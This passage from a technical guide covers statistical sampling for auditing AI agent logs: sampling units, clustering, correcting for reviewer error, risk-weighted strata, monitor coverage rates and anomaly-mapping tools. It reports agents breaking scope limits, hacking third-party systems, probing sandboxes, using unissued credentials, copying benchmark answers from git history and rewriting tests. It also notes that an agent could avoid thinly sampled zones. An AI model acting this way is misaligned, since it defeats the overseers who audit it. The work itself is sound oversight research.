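Every calculation so far has assumed that each sampled item is a run. Auditors can also sample single actions, or everything belonging to one user account or project. The choice affects what a reviewer can recognise and what the resulting rate means.

| Unit drawn | What the reviewer can see | What the estimated rate describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
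| Action | One command, perhaps with what came before it | Share of actions that are harmful | Misses harm that depends on several actions |
| Trajectory | One run from instruction to final report | Share of runs with at least one harmful action | Long runs are slow to read, and harm may span several runs |
| User account | Everything one user's agents did in a period | Share of accounts with at least one harmful run | Busy accounts are enormous, and one person may have several |
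| Project | All the agents and shared files on one piece of work | Share of projects with at least one harmful run | There are few to draw from, so the worst is easy to miss |

Suppose a run contains 20 harmful actions and the auditor samples single actions at 0.2%. The chance of reading at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.998^20, or about 4%. Sampling whole runs at 0.2% requires roughly the same amount of reading but gives only a 0.2% chance of reading this run. Sampling actions therefore looks about 20 times better.

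The advantage disappears if the reviewer can rarely recognise the harm from a single action. If the reviewer would recognise it only one time in 20, the chance of a finding falls back to about 0.2%. The copy command in the billing example and the authentication token that OpenAI's model split in two would both be hard to catch this way.

The context a reviewer needs can also come much earlier in the transcript. In one of Anthropic's incident transcripts, Opus 4.7 discovered the real company's system at action 1,816. A reviewer who saw only the next command would not know that the exercise had a fictional target with a similar name.

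An auditor could draw actions at random and read the whole run around each one, but the amount of reading grows quickly. If 0.2% of actions are sampled, a run of 500 actions has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them, so the auditor would end up reading most of the long runs. Longer runs would also be overrepresented, and the auditor would have to correct for that before estimating a rate.

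Anthropic's system is a compromise. One of its monitors receives the prompt as well as the model's response, so its input includes at least some of what led up to an action. The monitor's highest sampling rate is 25%, but about half of the tokens from agent setups reach it, presumably because later prompts repeat earlier parts of the conversation.

For most audits, the best unit to sample is the trajectory, meaning one whole run. The auditor can count a run as harmful if any action in it is harmful. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule on 30 security tasks that an agent can complete only by breaking a stated limit on what it may access. The rule gives one clear rate of harmful runs, but it treats a run with one minor violation the same as a run with 50 serious ones, so reviewers should record severity separately.

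The same test shows that an auditor who reads only final outputs will miss violations. In 227 runs, the agents broke the limit and submitted the secret they were looking for. A judge model that could search the full trajectories flagged another 331 runs for trying something forbidden without submitting the secret. Some of those flags were mistaken, but in 46 of these runs the log showed that the agent had obtained the secret and then withheld it.

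Sampling whole accounts or projects instead of individual runs makes sense when the harm is visible only across runs, as with a hijacked account or the notebook through which Claude agents influenced one another. But there are far fewer accounts or projects than runs. If a company has 200 projects and harm occurs in only one, an auditor who randomly samples 20 projects has a 10% chance of including it, even if those 20 contain a million runs.

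### When many runs share a cause

Harmful runs often come in groups, which statisticians call clusters. The seven Claude runs all came from one outside partner's misconfigured exercises, and four were repeats of the same evaluation.

The detection formula still holds when harmful runs are clustered, provided the auditor draws runs one at a time from the whole frame. The chance of including at least one of seven harmful runs is the same whether they came from one task or seven. Clustering can lower that chance when the auditor draws logs in batches, which is tempting because companies store them that way. At a 25% sampling rate, drawing runs separately gives an 87% chance of including at least one of the seven. If each incident's runs are in one batch, four batches contain harmful runs and the chance falls to 68%. If all seven runs are in a single batch from the partner, it is 25%.

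Clustering also matters when an auditor uses past logs to predict future behaviour. An auditor can learn a lot about one task from fifty runs of it, but much less about next month's tasks.

Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains how to adjust for this with a quantity called the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)·ρ

Here b is the number of items drawn from each cluster, and ρ measures how alike items in the same cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than items from different clusters) to 1 (identical). Dividing the sample size by D gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would provide about as much information.

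Stevenson's example is a survey of whether households still use donated cooking stoves. With 75 households per village and ρ of 0.2, D is 15.8. The survey needs 96 villages, or 7,200 households, to match the precision of about 450 independently chosen households.

An audit can lose just as much to clustering. Suppose 3,000 clean reviews consist of 50 runs from each of 60 tasks, again with ρ of 0.2. D is 10.8, so the effective sample is about 278 runs, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1%, compared with 0.1% if the runs were independent. The bound is only approximate, because a sample with no harm in it can't show how strongly that harm clusters. The auditor has to estimate ρ from a more common fault and assume that the two cluster similarly.

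When a sample contains enough faults, an auditor can measure the effect of clustering directly from the data. Caldwell and colleagues ran each model six times on each of their 30 tasks under a stated limit, for 180 runs per model. They calculated the margin of error with a task-clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 30 tasks at random from the 30, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time from all the runs of the chosen tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within the limit in 70% of its runs, with a 95% interval from 57% to 82%. Treating the runs as independent would have given 63% to 77%. About 54 independent runs would produce an interval as wide as the bootstrap's.

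An auditor therefore usually learns more from new tasks than from further runs of a task already in the sample. But once a harmful run turns up, other runs from the same task and set-up are the obvious place to look next.

### Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes

Each harmless run the reviewer flags raises the estimated rate of harm, and each harmful run it misses lowers the estimate. An auditor who knows how often the reviewer makes each mistake can apply a standard correction.

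Let p be the true share of harmful runs, q the share that the reviewer flags, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Correct flags make up r·p of all runs and mistaken flags make up f·(1 − p), so:

q = r·p + f·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, and they use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

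*ScopeBench* applies this correction to agent logs. In 9.4% of its runs under a stated limit, Opus 4.8 handed in a secret that it could have obtained only by breaking the limit. The judge model flagged 22.7% of the remaining runs. Counting every flag as a violation gives an overall violation rate of 30%. An expert then checked 100 runs from across the models without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert found no violation that the judge had missed, but the judge had flagged an estimated 9.5% of the harmless runs. The corrected share for the remaining runs is (22.7 − 9.5) / (100 − 9.5), or 14.6%, which lowers the overall violation rate to about 22.6%.

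The correction works here because violations were common, but it is close to useless when harm is rare. In the earlier example of a million trajectories, the monitor flagged 10,079, with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Putting those values into the formula gives the true total of 100 harmful runs. But an auditor who thought the false-positive rate was 0.9% would estimate 1,364 harmful runs, and one who thought it was 1.1% would estimate about minus 1,170. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 3.8 million harmless runs.

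Negative estimates are a familiar problem. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, report that the method often produces them, and they criticise its users for treating a test's error rates as known when they are themselves estimates from data. Later treatments include that uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to AI judges and give its approximate variance, which in the notation used here is:

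[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

The reviewer reads n runs, and people label m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful runs to measure the reviewer's error rates. When harm is uncommon, p² is so small that the last term is almost zero, so most of the labelling effort should go into harmless runs. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first, then using the results to decide how to split the remaining labelling between the two groups.

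The HIV survey shows how uncertain a corrected estimate can be when the false-positive rate is measured on too few people. The rapid test was positive for 12 of 225 people, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, which researchers had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

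If a reviewer flags harmful runs barely more often than harmless ones, the denominator, r − f, is close to zero, and small errors in the other figures become large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the denominator can also vary with the model under review. When one AI judge marked answers to biology questions, r − f was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In the biology tests, using one model's error rates to correct the results for both could reverse the comparison, giving a confident but wrong result that the better model was worse.

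Lee and colleagues argue that a judge's error rates can be reused when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, provided its errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. That is reasonable to assume when the same agent does the same kind of work. Fiedler's results are a good reason not to assume it when a company replaces the agent's model, because a new model may write more persuasive reasoning or hide its mistakes better. After such a change, the auditor should label a fresh set of runs.

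For rare harm, it is better to have a person check every flag in the sample. This removes most of the false positives, so the auditor no longer has to subtract an estimate of them. In a sample of 10,000 runs, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 100 mistaken flags, which would take two weeks to review at Anthropic's pace of 50 a week. The estimated rate is then the number of confirmed harmful runs divided by n·r. If no harmful runs are confirmed, the rule of three gives the bound.

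### Rates, trends and checks on other methods

Random sampling works best for faults common enough to appear many times in the sample. If reviewers read 1,000 runs and find that the agent misreported its test results in 40, the estimated rate is 4%, with a 95% interval from about 2.8% to 5.2%. Because the runs are chosen at random, guesses about which ones are suspicious can't bias the estimate.

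A larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't correct the error from a reviewer who consistently misjudges the runs. GAO illustrates this with a scale that reads one pound off. Weighing more people on it gives a more precise average, but that average is still wrong by a pound.

Random samples are also good for tracking a rate over time, and consistent reviewer errors do less damage in this use. As long as r and f stay the same, the share of flagged runs changes by (r − f) times the change in the true rate. The reviewer will understate the change but get its direction right, apart from sampling error. If another 1,000 reviews the next month find 60 misreported results, the measured rate has risen by two percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 3.9. The increase is probably real, but it may be very small.

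The comparison fails if the company changes its reviewer model between the two months. The auditor can run the new model on a random part of the old sample to measure how much of the difference between the months came from the change of reviewer.

A company that chooses most runs for review by other methods should still review a small random sample, because it can reveal what those methods miss. Suppose a targeted search of a million runs finds 20 cases in which an agent used a credential that nobody had given it. Reviewers then read 2,000 random runs from the same million and find four such cases. That implies about 2,000 cases in total, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at around 545. The targeted search therefore found at most a few percent of them.

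## Sampling more heavily where the risk is higher

An auditor who samples at random from all runs will mostly review runs in which the agent could have done little damage. If 2% of a company's runs can reach customer data or live servers, only about 2% of the reviews will cover those runs. Stratified sampling avoids this by having the auditor sort the runs into groups, called strata, and sample at random within each group at a rate set for that group.

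### Sorting runs into strata

Nobody has reviewed the runs yet, so the auditor has to sort them by facts that a program can read from every log.

| Fact | Why it matters | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions held | They limit the damage an agent can do | The agent may use a key that nobody gave it |
| Tools called | Some tools can only read, others can change things | A command line can do almost anything |
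| Irreversible actions | Nobody can take back a deletion, payment or publication | The action may be hidden inside a script |
| Sensitive systems reached | The same mistake costs more there | A real system can look like a test one |
| Model version | A new model has no track record | A model can be safe at one kind of task and reckless at another |
| User complaints | Somebody has already noticed a problem | Users don't complain about harm they can't see |

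An auditor who sorted runs only by the permissions issued to them would have rated the billing agent in the first worked case as low risk, because the agent did the harm with a colleague's key. Auditors should therefore also sort by the credentials that appear in the tool calls, and treat a run as high risk if those credentials don't match the permissions it was issued.

Model version is hard to use alone as a guide to which logs are riskier, because the ranking of models can change with the task. After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises whose only solution was out of bounds, and counted the runs in which each model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Sonnet 4.6 in 27%. Anthropic also set coding tasks that an agent could finish only by probing or breaking its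 sandbox. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate on these, at 70%, and Mythos 5.1 never tried. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary work, but the change in ranking is a good reason to group logs by both model and type of task.

Some tasks also make agents more likely to cause harm. Anthropic says that cybersecurity evaluations reward persistence in getting around obstacles, and that agents often look for another way when a target is offline or a task is impossible. A program can detect some of these situations. For example, a rule that selected runs that continued after the agent tried to stop would have put the January run of Opus 4.6 in a small group of suspicious runs.

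Three to six groups are usually enough. Combining six yes-or-no facts would make 64 groups, and 10,000 reviews would give each group about 156 on average. If all 156 reviews found no harm, the auditor could conclude only that harm occurs in no more than about 2% of that group's runs. To keep the number of groups small, the auditor can rank the facts by seriousness and assign each run to the group for the most serious one that applies, so that no run belongs to two groups. Complaints may arrive days after a run ends, so the auditor should either wait before sorting the runs or draw a second sample from runs with late complaints.

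### Dividing the reviews

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful. Its rules rate 20,000 runs as high risk, including 80 of the harmful ones. The auditor can review 10,000 runs. For simplicity, assume reviewers recognise every harmful run they read.

A uniform sample covers 1% of each group and includes one harmful run on average. If the auditor instead assigns 9,000 reviews to the high-risk group, they cover 45% of it, and the reviewers find about 36 of its 80 harmful runs.

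The remaining 1,000 reviews cover about 0.1% of the other 980,000 runs and have only a 2% chance of including any of the 20 harmful runs there. If all 1,000 are clean, the harm rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which is nearly 3,000 harmful runs. The uniform sample would have put 9,800 reviews there, and if those were all clean, the limit would be about 300.

If an auditor samples a stratum of N runs at rate s, they read N·s runs, and the upper bound on the number of harmful runs is N × 3/(N·s), which simplifies to 3/s. This bound depends only on the sampling rate, whereas the upper bound on the rate of harm, 3/(N·s), depends on how many runs the auditor reads.

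The company's risk rating may be wrong. The table keeps the same 100 harmful runs and changes where they are.

| Harmful runs in the high-risk group | Harmful runs elsewhere | Found by uniform sample | Found by 9,000/1,000 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 1 | 36 |
| 20 | 80 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |

Even when 80% of the harm lies outside the high-risk group, the targeted audit finds nine times as many harmful runs as the uniform one. It loses its advantage only when the high-risk group holds 2% of the harm, which is also its share of the runs. A crude risk rating is therefore good enough for finding harm, as long as it is better than chance.

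A crude rating is much worse for judging where the harm is. In the reversed case, reviewers find about nine harmful runs in the high-risk group and, 92% of the time, none outside it. The auditor will probably conclude that the rating was right, and may move more reviews into the high-risk group next time, although four fifths of the harm is elsewhere.

### Weighting what the reviewers find

Harmful runs are much more common in a risk-weighted sample than in the traffic it came from. In the original example, 36 of the 10,000 reviewed runs, or 0.36%, are harmful. Someone who applied that rate to all one million runs would estimate 3,600 harmful runs, when the true number is 100.

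To correct for this, the auditor gives each harmful run found an inverse-probability weight of 1/s, where s is the run's probability of being selected. A run with a 45% chance of selection counts as about 2.2 runs, and a run from the rest of the traffic counts as 980. Adding up the weights of all the harmful runs found gives the estimated total.

Dividing the 36 harmful runs found in the high-risk group by 0.45 gives 80, which is correct for that group. The rest of the traffic usually adds nothing, so the overall estimate is usually about 80. In the 2% of audits that find a harmful run there, that run adds 980 and raises the estimate to about 1,060. The average over many audits is 100, the true total, but a single audit is unlikely to give an estimate near it.

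The size of these swings depends on how the auditor divides the reviews. A harmful run adds 1/s to the estimate with probability s and otherwise adds nothing, so it contributes (1 − s)/s to the variance. If stratum h contains K_h harmful runs and has sampling rate s_h, the variance of the estimated total is:

Σ K_h·(1 − s_h)/s_h

The table applies this to four ways of dividing the 10,000 reviews.

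| Reviews in high-risk group / rest | Harmful runs found | Standard error of the estimated total (true total 100) | Limit on harmful runs in the rest if those reviews are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 9,800 (uniform) | 1 | 99 | 300 |
| 2,200 / 7,800 | 9 | 56 | 380 |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 20 | 64 | 590 |
| 9,000 / 1,000 | 36 | 140 | 2,940 |

The split that finds the most harm gives the worst estimate of the total. An equal split looks like a sensible compromise here because it finds 20 harmful runs and its standard error is only slightly above the lowest in the table.

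The 2,200/7,800 split is close to the one that minimises the variance. To minimise it, the auditor would set each stratum's sampling rate in proportion to the square root of its harm rate. Harm is 196 times as common in the high-risk stratum, so the best sampling rate there is about 14 times as high. The auditor has to estimate the harm rates from earlier audits, but the square root makes the sampling rates less sensitive to errors in those estimates.

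Severity affects the best sampling rate more than frequency does. An auditor who wants to estimate total damage, rather than the number of harmful runs, should sample a stratum at ten times the rate if each harm there does ten times as much damage, but at only about three times the rate if harm is ten times as common. This is a reason to sample heavily from agents that can delete backups or make payments, even if they have rarely done anything wrong.

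When reviewers find a harmful run in a thinly sampled stratum, the auditor should report that stratum separately, with its interval. One harmful run in 1,000 reviews is compatible with anything from about 25 to 5,400 harmful runs among the 980,000. The auditor should then draw a fresh random sample from the same stratum and estimate the harm rate from that sample alone. Auditors draw the second sample only when the first contains a harmful run, so including the first would push the estimate up.

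This works only if the company saves each run's selection probability when it draws the sample, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it after the rules have changed. If a run could be selected by two independent routes, one with a 5% chance and the other with a 0.2% chance, its selection probability is 1 − 0.95 × 0.998, or about 5.2%. Runs that reviewers read because of a tip or a search have no known selection probability, so the auditor should count them as findings but leave them out of the estimate.

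### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a system of this kind that covers the company's internal use of its models. One monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only the model's reply in each exchange, while another, based on Opus 4.8, also reads the prompt.

For each rate, the last column below shows how many harmful exchanges could still exist if a monitor that never missed anything found none. The calculation uses the same reasoning as the 3/s shortcut and assumes a separate random draw for each exchange.

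| Traffic from most internal users | Monitor reads | Share sampled | Harmful exchanges that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended thinking, from the most common agent set-ups | Reply | All | 0 |
| Other replies with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Reply | 5% | 58 |
| Exchanges in the most common coding set-ups where a tool call might have an impact | Prompt and reply | 25% | 10 |
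| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and reply | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| All traffic, as an extra | Prompt and reply | 0.02%, not consistently | 15,000 |

The Opus 4.8 monitor also reads everything that the reply-only monitor flags. This design is reasonable because the cheap first reading covers all of the busiest agent traffic and directs the more informed reading to exchanges that look suspicious. But an exchange in the top row can still go unnoticed if the reply looks harmless without its prompt.

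GovAI recommends that companies report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, and Anthropic's list provides much of this information. But the published rates don't come with traffic volumes, so outsiders can use them to bound the number of harmful exchanges but not to work out how common harm is in each tier.

The security blogger's claim that the cyber incidents all fell in the 0.2% tier is doubtful. The blogger names the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 as the main cause of Anthropic's higher misalignment rating, but that was the institute's own test, so "internal API traffic" is an odd description of it. Anthropic checked only afterwards whether its internal monitors *would have* caught the incidents in the outside partner's exercises, which suggests that the monitors weren't being used on those runs at the time. Its August 31 account gives no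 sampling rate for evaluation transcripts, so the rate could have been higher or lower than 0.2%, or even zero.

The sampling rate would have mattered more for some incidents than for others. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the attack lasted about 150 actions. Given the monitor's later flag rate of about half, sampling those actions at 0.2% would have given about a 14% chance of at least one flag. At 25%, a flag would have been almost certain. For the Mythos 5 run, where the flag rate was 1%, sampling at 0.2% would have produced an average of one flag per 50,000 actions, and sampling at 25% would have produced one per 400. Fixing the monitor would have helped much more in that run than raising the sampling rate.

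Anthropic says it has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal agent use of its frontier models, and that it now also runs a classifier over internal traffic with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

### Ranking runs with simple rules

Stratified sampling gives every run in a group the same chance of being selected. An auditor can make finer distinctions by scoring each run individually, if the score takes almost no computation. In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) tested a scoring system that uses fixed rules and no language model calls.

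Some rules check the conversation for a user rephrasing or correcting a request, near-identical replies from the agent, a demand to speak to a human, or thanks at the end. Others check for tool calls that return nothing useful or that the agent repeats with the same or slightly different inputs. The system also detects outages and usage limits, but Chen and colleagues left these out of the sampling score because they reflect the surrounding system more than the agent's decisions.

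The researchers used stored runs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail customer service for users simulated by a language model. They drew 100 runs at random, 100 with at least ten user messages, and 100 using the rules. Three annotators read all 300 in shuffled order without knowing how each run was chosen. They judged whether each run contained enough evidence for a developer to form a plausible idea for improving the agent, and settled disagreements by majority vote.

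| How the runs were chosen | Useful to a developer | Agent failed the task | Useful among successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 54% | 37% | 41% |
| At least ten user messages | 74% | 70% | 50% |
| By the rules | 82% | 52% | 67% |

The rules clearly beat random selection but did not clearly beat counting messages, since a gap of 82% to 74% could easily be chance in samples of this size (p = 0.232). Chen and colleagues argue that the rules are still better because the message count mostly picks out failed tasks. When they adjusted both samples to match the random sample's mix of failed and successful tasks, the figures were 77.6% for the rules and 62.7% for the message count.

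Successful runs are more interesting for an audit than failed ones, because an agent can complete its task by doing something forbidden. Chen and colleagues say that the useful successful runs included policy violations that did not stop the agent from finishing. The gap between the rules and the message count could be due to chance, since the comparison includes only 48 and 30 successful runs.

The study measured how useful the selected runs were to developers, which is different from how often they contained rare harm. More than half of the randomly sampled runs were useful, so even a perfect selection method could have improved on random sampling by a factor of only 1.85. The rules improved on it by a factor of 1.52. In the example of a million runs, the high-risk group contains harm at 40 times the average rate, and the study does not show that rules about repetition and frustration could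 achieve anything similar. The annotators also disagreed about what counted as useful, with individual approval rates ranging from 57% to 74%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules won't pick out a run that is fluent and unremarkable but wrong. The billing agent's run, with a single denied request and a passing test, would probably get a low score. An auditor looking for harm could use the same lightweight method with different rules, which might flag a credential that belongs to someone else, a network address outside the permitted list, or a command that deletes files the agent did not create.

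The auditor should use the score to set each run's sampling rate. Reading only the runs with the highest scores would give every other run a selection probability of zero, and no weight can correct for that.

### A minimum rate everywhere

The main weakness of risk-weighted sampling is that auditors base the weights on harms they already fear. Anthropic concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents, but the break-ins happened in evaluations. Anthropic says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. A risk rating based on its earlier tests would not have covered that combination.

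If sampling rates follow obvious rules, an agent could also learn where they are low and use this to avoid review. thezvi opposes leaving any zone unmonitored, and objects in particular to skipping steps without tool calls, because a model could use them to plan or to persuade a user.

The remedy is a minimum sampling rate for every stratum, including those that seem harmless. Anthropic's 0.02% tier is a version of this, but the rate is very low. If all of a model's harmful actions fell in that tier, it could take about 3,500 of them before the chance that the monitor had read at least one reached 50%. Coverage is also inconsistent, so auditors cannot reliably weight what the monitor finds.

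The 3/s shortcut can help set the minimum rate. Suppose the company wants to rule out more than 500 harmful runs among the 980,000 it considers low risk if reviewers find none in their sample. The minimum rate is then 3/500, or 0.6%, which takes 5,880 of the 10,000 reviews. With the remaining 4,120, reviewers would find about 16 of the 80 harmful runs in the high-risk group, compared with 36 under the 9,000/1,000 split. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful runs they read, the minimum rate has to double to 1.2%, and the low-risk group alone would need 11,760 reviews. The company would then have to pay for more reviews or accept a limit higher than 500.

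Repeating the audit also makes it more likely to catch harmful runs that were classed as low-risk. Suppose the company has a million similar runs every month, with 80 of the 100 harmful ones in the supposedly low-risk group. If it reviews 1,000 runs from that group each month, it has a 62% chance of finding at least one of the harmful ones within a year. With 5,000 a month, the chance is 99%. Once reviewers find one, the auditor can look for a feature that the rules didn't include, such as a broken target or a failed attempt to stop, and put runs that share it in their own stratum.

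## Looking for unusual trajectories

To find harms that no risk rating covers, auditors can select unusual runs without deciding in advance what harm would look like. A person then reads those runs and judges whether anything is wrong.

Looking for unusual trajectories is still necessary when an AI monitor reads everything, because the monitor may not recognise misbehaviour that nobody has described to it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs. Some agents used the git log command to look up the official fix in the project's version history. When the researchers showed one of these commands to Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the behaviour as routine, and it recognised the problem only after they described the exploit.

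### From logs to a map

Hodoscope is a tool for finding unusual actions in agent logs. A language model first summarises each action in about 20 words, half on what the agent did and half on why it seems to have done it. The summaries leave out the names of files, libraries and functions, so reading a source file gets almost the same description in every project. Otherwise actions would tend to group by project instead of by behaviour.

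Another model converts each summary into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to summaries with similar meanings. A method called t-SNE then places the actions on a flat map and is designed to keep similar ones close together. For example, searches for a function end up in one area and test runs in another.

The auditor also has to choose groups to compare. These could be two models doing the same tasks, one model doing two kinds of task, or this month's runs and last month's. For each group, Hodoscope estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups:

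Δ(p) = f(p) − average density of the other groups at p

Here p is a point on the map and f(p) is the density of the reviewed group's actions at that point. Hodoscope colours the map red where Δ is positive, meaning that this group takes those kinds of actions more often than the others. The reviewer clicks on a few actions in each red area and reads the originals. If a company's new model searched for other people's keys much more often than the old one, those searches could form a red area even if nobody had listed that behaviour as a risk.

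For reviewers who prefer a list, Hodoscope ranks the actions by a weight based on Δ times the distance to the nearest action already listed. The list starts in the most distinctive part of the map and then spreads out, so the reviewer doesn't have to read many copies of the same command.

Mapping single actions works better than averaging all the steps of a run into one vector. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in agent runs, reports that standard outlier detectors did poorly on such averages, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) below 0.70. If one step in 100 is strange, it accounts for only 1% of the average. Training a model to check whether each run matched its task raised the score to about 0.82, but the model performed poorly on new log formats and did not account for the order of the steps.

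### A flaw in a benchmark

The Commit0 benchmark gives an agent a software library with much of the code removed and asks it to write the missing parts. Its builders had left the original code in the version history. When Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models, they saw an area of version-history commands marked in red for one of them, MiniMax-M2.5. The agent was finding the original code and copying it. Nobody had reported this flaw before. After the maintainers removed the history, the scores of five models fell.

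| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

These scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that there were 16 tasks and that four of the models each completed two fewer. Any one of those drops could be partly chance. MiniMax-M2.5 completed five fewer tasks and took nearly four times as long when it had to write the code itself, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

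The researchers also rediscovered two known exploits. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, they compared GPT-5's actions with its actions on ordinary SWE-bench tasks. The red areas contained several kinds of cheating, including rewriting tests and adding special cases to satisfy them. On SWE-bench, they compared the model iQuest-Coder-V1 with four others and found the git log exploit in a cluster that made up only 2% of iQuest's actions. Each of the three searches took the researchers under ten minutes and at most 12 actions.

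### How much reading the map saves

Zhong and colleagues estimate that Hodoscope reduces review effort by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with uniform sampling. They measured how far down the list a reviewer would have to read to reach the first action that was itself misbehaviour. A program identified these actions using fixed rules, such as whether the agent had edited a test file. They repeated each test ten times, using a random half of the data each time.

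| Test | Share of actions that were misbehaviour | First example, random order | First example, Hodoscope order | Examples in first 20, random | Examples in first 20, Hodoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 6th | 1st | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 91st | 4th | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| iQuest on SWE-bench | 3.3% | 29th | 3rd | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The 23 comes from ImpossibleBench and the 6 from Commit0. Both measure only how quickly a reviewer reaches the first example. Over the first 20 actions, Hodoscope found about six times as many examples as random order on ImpossibleBench, but less than twice as many on the other two tests. This is partly by design, since the list moves on to other parts of the map once it has covered one.

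The misbehaviour in these tests was also far more common than severe harm usually is in deployment. If it made up one action in 100,000, a reviewer sampling at random would need to read about 100,000 actions to find it, and there is no evidence that a reviewer using Hodoscope would still need to read only four. The Hodoscope paper warns that misbehaviour in very few runs may not form a visible cluster. It also measured the reduction in reading only within the group known to contain the exploit, whereas an auditor who didn't know which of 15 models had misbehaved would have 15 lists to read. The estimate is therefore most relevant to behaviour an agent repeats, such as a learned shortcut.

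Both the comparison between groups and the summaries matter. The first example on ImpossibleBench fell from 4th place to 62nd without the comparison, and the first example on SWE-bench fell from 3rd to 31st without the summaries. Summarising is the main expense, but weaker models from 2024 produced summaries and vectors that worked about as well as the default ones. Mapping 11,855 actions cost about $35. At that price, mapping a million agent runs of 100 actions each would cost around $295,000, so a large company would probably use a cheaper model or map only a sample.

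Isolated points on the map are a worse guide than newly crowded areas. When iQuest's actions were ranked by how poorly they fitted the other models' clusters, it took 87 actions on average to reach the first exploit, three times as many as in random order, even though the best setting was chosen using the right answers. Many isolated actions are just oddities, while an agent that has found a shortcut tends to reuse it, which crowds one area of the map. But a single severe act could also be an isolated point, so auditors should still read a few actions from the sparse areas.

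Once reviewers recognise a new kind of misbehaviour, they can describe it in an AI monitor's prompt, but this doesn't always make the monitor better. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the prompts of several monitors, each set to flag 5% of honest runs. GPT-4.1's recall rose from 36% to 44%, but recall for GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger monitor, fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have narrowed its search to those particular tricks.

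### Starting from unhappy users

A user's reaction can also show that something went wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI judges to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. Without a list of faults to look for, the judges then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and grouped their findings by theme. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

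In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete some data but didn't make clear whether it should delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user then reported that all their data was gone. Without that complaint, a reviewer would have struggled to tell that the code was wrong. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and left the user waiting for hours.

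The judge caught some cases by luck. In one, a user had ChatGPT polish a message pleading for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge picked out the conversation because of the distress in the user's messages rather than any unhappiness with ChatGPT.

A doubling is useful when violations are common but doesn't help much when they are rare. Suppose 5% of conversations deteriorate, and these are twice as likely as the others to contain a certain violation. The table shows how many conversations a reviewer would have to read, on average, for each violation found.

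| Share of all conversations with the violation | Reading at random | Reading only soured conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 53 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 525,000 |

The soured conversations would also contain only about 10% of all violations, whereas the high-risk group in the earlier example of a million runs contained 80% of the harm. User sentiment is therefore more useful for discovering kinds of problem that nobody had listed than for finding rare, severe harm. It also depends on capable judges. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 detected problems better than the older o3, which did better than o1.

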